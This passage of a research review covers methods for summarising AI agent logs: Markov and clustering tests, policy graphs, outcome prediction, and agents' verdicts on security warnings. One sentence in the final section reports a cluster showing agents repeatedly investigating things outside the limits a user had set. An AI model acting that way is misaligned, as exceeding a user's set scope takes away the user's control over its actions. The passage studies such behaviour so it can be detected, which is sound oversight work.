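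The subject groups showed where the agents' verdicts were unreliable. All four agents were right only about a quarter of the time about front-end and network-security warnings, but nearly always right about code they had identified as third-party or unused. The activity groups could not provide this information, which would help someone decide when to trust the agents.

The reason for the low accuracy is less clear than the groups suggest. On front-end warnings, the agents said "vulnerable" 88% of the time, and in each subject group only 5% to 18% of the warnings were real. If p is the share of real flaws, an agent that said "vulnerable" at that rate without looking at the code would be right with probability

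$$0.88p + 0.12(1-p)$$

which is between 16% and 26%. The agents' accuracy is within this range, so the group may mainly show a readiness to raise the alarm about this kind of code. The group of third-party and unused code has the opposite bias. An agent that describes code as unused is usually about to dismiss the warning, and most dismissals are correct because most warnings are false.

### How much the previous step matters

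*Taxi* also tested the Markov assumption on held-out runs. Without any context, the uncertainty about which of the 29 activities would come next was about 4.2 bits, equivalent to 18 equally likely possibilities. Knowing the current activity reduced it to about 3.3 bits, or 10 possibilities, and also knowing the previous activity removed at most another 0.02 bits. Drawing arrows only between consecutive activities therefore loses very little of the information that the last two activities give about the next one.

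But 3.3 bits is a lot of uncertainty. A graph can pass the Markov test and still predict the next step poorly, because the test checks only whether one more step of history would help. An agent's choice might depend on something it read six steps earlier. A small effect of the previous step would also be hard to detect, because there are 841 possible pairs of activities and an average of only about a hundred steps per pair, even if all four agents' logs are pooled. For SWE-agent, seven steps of history removed over a third of the remaining uncertainty. The difference may come from the longer memory, the different labels or the different task.

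*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) makes a similar test part of building the graph. Its method clusters steps into m groups, adds "success" and "failure" as end states, and compares a chain that remembers one step with a chain that remembers two. The longer memory always fits the same recordings at least as well, so the comparison charges for its extra parameters:

$$\Delta = -2(\ell_2 - \ell_1) + 2(k_2 - k_1)$$

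Here ℓ is the log-likelihood, a measure of how well each chain fits, and k is its number of free parameters. The method keeps the one-step chain if Δ is positive. With eight groups, each row of transition probabilities has ten possible destinations and nine free parameters, so the one-step chain has 72 parameters and the two-step chain about 576. The method therefore prefers the two-step chain only if it raises the log-likelihood by more than 504. A short log rarely produces a gain that large, so a positive Δ may mean only that the log is too small to justify a longer memory.

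The same method adds one imaginary observation to every possible transition so that unrecorded transitions don't get a probability of zero. For a group with 12 recorded exits and 12 possible destinations, half of the 24 observations used to estimate the probabilities would be imaginary. The method passed its own checks on seven sets of controlled traces, but applying it to raw logs from the standard agent benchmarks remains future work.

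### Opposite verdicts after the same investigation

*Taxi* profiles an agent's behaviour by counting how often each activity occurs in a run. It compares profiles by cosine similarity, which is 1 if the activities occur in the same proportions and 0 if the runs share no activities. The warning being examined evidently shaped the investigation more than the model did. Profiles from different models examining the same warning had an average similarity of 0.58, compared with 0.29 for profiles from the same model examining different warnings.

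Pairs of models that reached opposite verdicts were almost as similar as pairs that agreed. The difference in similarity was 0.022 (95% interval 0.009 to 0.034). In one case, Claude and DeepSeek read the same three configuration files in the same order and looked up the same vulnerability pattern, but one then called an unrestricted database volume a flaw and the other called it a false alarm.

A policy graph would show these two runs following the same path until the last node before the verdict, then splitting seemingly at random. It would show that the agents disagreed but not what they disagreed about, because the models differed in how they weighed the same evidence. Profiles are even less sensitive to this difference, since a run averages about eight steps and the verdict is only one of them. If two eight-step runs share seven activities, once each, and end in different kinds of verdict,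 their similarity is still 7/8.

Asking a direct question about the text recovered some of the information missing from the graph. *Taxi* used a decision model, which answers yes-or-no questions with a probability, to check whether the agent's 1,546 verdicts of "vulnerable" showed how an attacker's input could reach the flagged code or only that the code looked risky. Verdicts that showed a path were right 18% of the time, and the others 9%. Keyword patterns are poorly suited to such questions because a pattern meant to find claims that input is safe will also match a sentence explaining why a safety function is not enough.

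### Clusters and the outcome of a run

*Divergent Paths* (October 2026) tested how much information clustering discards by trying to predict whether a run succeeded. The researchers ran each task 50 times with each of three language models and kept only tasks with both successes and failures. A separate text model turned each action and result into an embedding. Unlike embeddings taken from robot policies, these describe the words in the log rather than the agent's internal representation. A density-based algorithm then clustered the steps of each task, turning each run into a sequence of cluster numbers.

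A simple classifier learned to predict success from about 33 of these sequences per task. It used the clusters that a run visited, regardless of order, either alone or together with short sequences of up to two or five clusters. One alternative was to average all the embeddings in a run, without clustering. Another was Precog-RM, a small network trained on other tasks to place successful runs far from failed ones. The table shows the AUROC, averaged over the three language models.

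| Benchmark | Average of embeddings | Clusters visited | Plus pairs | Plus sequences up to five | Precog-RM |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Customer service (Tau2-Bench) | 0.910 | 0.899 | 0.901 | 0.876 | 0.935 |
| Calling functions (BFCLv3) | 0.894 | 0.893 | 0.906 | 0.890 | 0.891 |
| Medical diagnosis (AgentClinic) | 0.798 | 0.749 | 0.731 | 0.704 | 0.808 |

Replacing thousands of numbers per step with one cluster number barely lowered scores on the first two benchmarks and lowered them by about five points on medical diagnosis. Precog-RM scored highest in seven of the nine combinations of model and benchmark, but it doesn't produce groups that can be drawn as nodes.

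In a policy graph, each cluster is a node and each pair of consecutive clusters is an arrow. Adding pairs to the single clusters changed the average score by less than two points in either direction, so the nodes a run visited predicted its success nearly as well as the nodes and arrows together. However, the classifier may have been unable to use the order of the clusters because it had only 33 runs to learn from. For one model on the function-calling tasks, adding pairs raised the score from 0.913 to 0.948.

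Because a cluster needs at least five steps, an action that occurs only three times in the 50 runs can't have its own. It will either join a larger cluster nearby or go into the extra state for leftover steps. If a wrong refund and a harmless apology both go into that state, the classifier receives the same state number for both, so it can learn whether unusual steps tend to precede failure but not which ones do.

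The choice of text mattered as much as the choice of algorithm. For one model on the customer-service tasks, clustering the actions and results together gave an AUROC of 0.866, while clustering the results alone gave 0.955. No choice of text was consistently best across the nine combinations. Although the agent's written reasoning contained information about the outcome, adding it to the clustered text lowered the score from 0.916 to 0.852 in the one case the researchers could test. Adding it hardly affected the results from averaged embeddings.

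On the medical tasks, the logged steps before the final diagnosis did not always determine whether it was right. The researchers took runs that had reached the diagnosis and had the same model repeat that last step ten times from the same history. For the three models in the table, between 20% and 80% of the repeated diagnoses were correct in 17% to 34% of the histories. In those cases, no grouping of the earlier steps can predict whether the agent's diagnosis will be right. With a newer model, GPT-5.6-Terra, all ten diagnoses were right or all ten were wrong for 95% of histories. This limit on prediction therefore came from the weaker models rather than from the task.

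### Real scale, but no answer key

Logs from many agent runs can reveal problems that no single run would. *Taxi* describes five cases from its users, most found with plain K-means clusters. In one, a search tool silently failed on certain patterns and reported that nothing matched. The agents tried something else and often finished their tasks, so each run looked normal. The fault became visible only when a cluster grouped many failed searches of the same form. In another case, a cluster showed agents repeatedly investigating things outside the limits a user had set. Merging helped here because the mistakes were common and similar. But these are anecdotes about successes, and nobody can count the problems the clusters hid.

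Measuring that requires knowing the right groups, which logs don't record. Predicting success is a common substitute, but the success labels can also be wrong. In the security log, all four agents contradicted the benchmark's label on 574 warnings, compared with about 120 expected if their errors were independent. Nearly half of these warnings came from one repository, where much of the code the agents flagged does look exploitable. *Taxi* suggests that the labels there may need to be rechecked. A graph that colours its nodes by accuracy would show any label errors as agent errors.

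When researchers deliberately add faults to an agent, they know some of what a summary of its behaviour should show. Lin and colleagues altered the instructions or tools of their customer-service agents, then ran the tests their method had generated. On average, the tests caught 28 of 32 agents with altered instructions but only 17 of 29 with faulty tools, partly because some agents noticed or worked around the wrong data. The experiment evaluated the tests and the model that judged them, but the same altered agents could also be used to check whether a known change in behaviour gets its own node.

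When logs have no labels or planted faults, a person or a model has to judge which behaviour is good. *Semantic Feature Analysis* (David, Mulian and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for improving an agent's instructions that can use such judgements. It runs one task many times, clusters the outputs at each stage and has a language model name the clusters. A person or another model then says which cluster is desirable, and each run is judged by its cluster. If a cluster contained both runs where the agent checked an order before refunding it and runs where it didn't, they would all get the same verdict. The reported experiments all used benchmarks with known outcomes rather than such judgements, so they don't show how well this version works.
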